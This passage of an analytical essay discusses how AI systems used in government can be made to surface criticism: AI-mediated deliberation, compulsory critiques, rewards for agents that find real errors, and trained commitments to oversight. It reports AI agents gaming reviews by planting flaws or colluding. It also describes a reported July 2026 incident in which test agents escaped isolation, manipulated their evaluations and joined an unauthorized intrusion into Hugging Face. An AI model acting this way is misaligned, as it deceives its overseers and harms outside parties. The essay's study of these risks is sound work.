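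For a governor that wants to find its mistakes, the critiques may be more useful than the final statement. Suppose only one resident knows that a new bus lane floods every winter. The machine looks for wording that the whole group will endorse, so it will probably leave this fact out, just as groups in hidden-profile experiments tend to neglect facts that only one member knows. The machine also cannot check whether the resident is right. A council that used it would do well to read the critiques too.

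### From five people to thousands

In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that a machine seeking approval from a very large group might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level and see where an objection had disappeared. However, a view held by one person at each table could still drop out at all 100 tables in the first round.

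Research on ordinary summaries suggests this risk is real. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models, not including the Habermas Machine, summarized up to 1,000 opinions at once. The summaries represented people less well if they thought they held a minority view. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for a question about tariffs and was about 0.02 for one about how AI changes people's lives. Another model scored the summaries, and its scores matched people's only moderately well.

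Designers can give minorities more protection through the voting rule. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes rules that let any group of voters block statements in proportion to its size. A minority would then have some power to stop a statement it found unacceptable, whereas by writing a critique it can only ask for a better one.

Large discussions also take a lot of people's time. To reduce this, *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. But Flechtner found that groups of AI agents do not argue like groups of people. In 1,320 simulated discussions of topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered, the agents were as respectful as people and justified their views about as well, but they began with only about a third as much variety of opinion and rarely defended incompatible positions. Giving agents the values of different real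 participants produced more variety than a human assembly has, but did not improve their score on the test of reasons and choices. That trial covered only three topics and two models, and newer models may do better. For now, a governor that consulted simulated citizens would risk hearing mostly variations on one opinion.

### Counter-arguments as a routine step

Governments don't have to use the Habermas Machine or act on its statements. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) proposes making criticism a compulsory part of official decisions. The title refers to Chinese chancellors who controlled what reached the emperor. More than 2,000 years ago, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer at court and called it a horse, then prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. Niu thinks an AI that selects and summarizes the documents and drafts the decision could gain similar power, leaving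 the human in charge with little more than the right to sign.

Under Niu's proposal, the system would have to include a critique or an opposing case with its first answer, and the office would record how it settled the disagreement. The file would then contain dissent even if no one was brave enough to voice it. The system would also log what it had found but left out, and why. In Australia, such a log might have shown that the Robodebt calculation left out people's fortnightly earnings.

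Niu's evidence is more about the problem than the remedy. In ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024, improvements in a country's online public services tended to be followed by years with no publicly recorded AI failures there. The main estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a second estimate that met it relied on only six countries. Niu acknowledges that a lack of recorded failures could mean officials had fixed their mistakes or hidden them. Niu also cites Robodebt as a failure that stayed out of public view, but newspapers and a Senate committee were discussing it by early 2017, and the government continued it despite the criticism.

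A compulsory critique could easily become a formality. A system that writes both the decision and the case against it can choose an objection it can already answer. People may also ignore an objection because it came from an AI. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models played devil's advocate or passed on dissenters' views. Majority members discounted messages they thought an AI had written.

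The record of how an office settled each disagreement would help only if somebody outside the office read it. Niu separately proposes an independent safety team with the power to block a system's release, and would look for proof of its independence in records of releases it had delayed or stopped. Auditors could similarly judge the critiques by how often they changed a decision. But a system could inflate this number by planting an obvious flaw in its first draft for the critique to find.

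Niu doubts that companies under competitive pressure would voluntarily slow down their own decisions, so Niu would rely on regulation and the terms of government contracts. A duty imposed this way avoids the weakness in the accuracy argument because it would remain even if the AI were sure it had nothing to learn, but someone has to be able to enforce it.

### Rewards for successful challenges

A duty to criticize does not ensure that anyone does it well. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes giving AI agents a reason to look for real errors. Its main example is a scientific journal in which agents write and review the papers. Publication would be provisional, and agents would earn rewards for new research, for repeating other agents' experiments, and for raising substantive challenges. If a finding failed, the journal would link the correction to later work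 that depended on it.

The agents' operators would also need credits to submit papers, and would earn them for adequate reviews. Reviewers would record their judgments before seeing anyone else's. They would come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, because ten copies of one model may all miss the same error, in which case their agreement is worth little more than a single opinion.

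The sizes of the rewards and penalties would determine which challenges agents made. Suppose an agent gains 9 points when a challenge succeeds and loses 1 when it fails. The agent gains on average by challenging whenever the chance of an error is above 10 percent. If it loses 9 points for a failed challenge, it will stay silent unless it thinks an error is more likely than not. If it loses nothing, it has no reason to hold back any challenge. A government that wanted to discourage criticism could quietly raise the penalty without changing the reward.

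Törnberg expects agents to exploit such rules, for example by writing superficial reviews or colluding. One agent could insert mistakes for another to find and then split the reward with it. Reviewing the reviews might help, but those reviewers could collude too. Törnberg runs an experimental journal of this kind, MoltJournal, and proposes giving matched groups of agents different rules and comparing how well they catch known errors in papers, but there are no results yet.

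Science is a favorable case for this design because other researchers can often repeat an experiment. A welfare agency could similarly reward an agent for finding a wrongly calculated debt, if a tribunal rather than the agency decided which challenges succeeded. Rewarding someone for showing that the agency had the wrong goal would be much harder. Törnberg leaves the choice of goals to people, and notes that experiments can test whether agents stick to an objective but not whether the objective is legitimate.

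### Commitments trained into a model

Developers have also tried to make models accept correction on principle. Anthropic uses a constitution, published in January 2026, to train its Claude models. When a model's aims conflict, the constitution generally puts safety first, which it defines as not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic chose this priority because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

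In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The Spec's foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of those values.

These commitments do not depend on whether criticism improves the model's decisions. A governor that was 99 percent sure of its policies would expect to do worse by obeying a fallible critic, but if it kept such a commitment, it would still let its overseers stop it. It would also let them correct its objective, which a governor interested only in accuracy would have no reason to allow.

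However, an AI can accept oversight without protecting critics in general. An AI running a tax office could accept every correction from the finance minister, including an order to close the complaints desk. It might object on other grounds, since the Model Spec also lists honesty and human agency among its values, but neither value by itself gives an ordinary taxpayer the power to make the AI reconsider.

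A more basic objection is that training may not produce the behavior a document describes. For example, OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged flattery when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o. Niu argues that nobody can observe a model's intentions, so nobody can be sure whether it shares its overseers' aims or has only learned to appear to.

A more serious failure followed in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents took part in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. According to Törnberg, they were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They organized attempts to manipulate their evaluations, and about 700 joined an unauthorized intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how the tests worked.

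Niu concludes that governments should rely on procedures that make wrongdoing impossible to hide, rather than on a model's good intentions. But the July agents got around the isolation meant to contain them, so external rules can fail too. Training can help, because a model that sincerely accepts correction is more likely to write an honest case against its own decision. If the training has failed, that case has to come from someone the model does not control.
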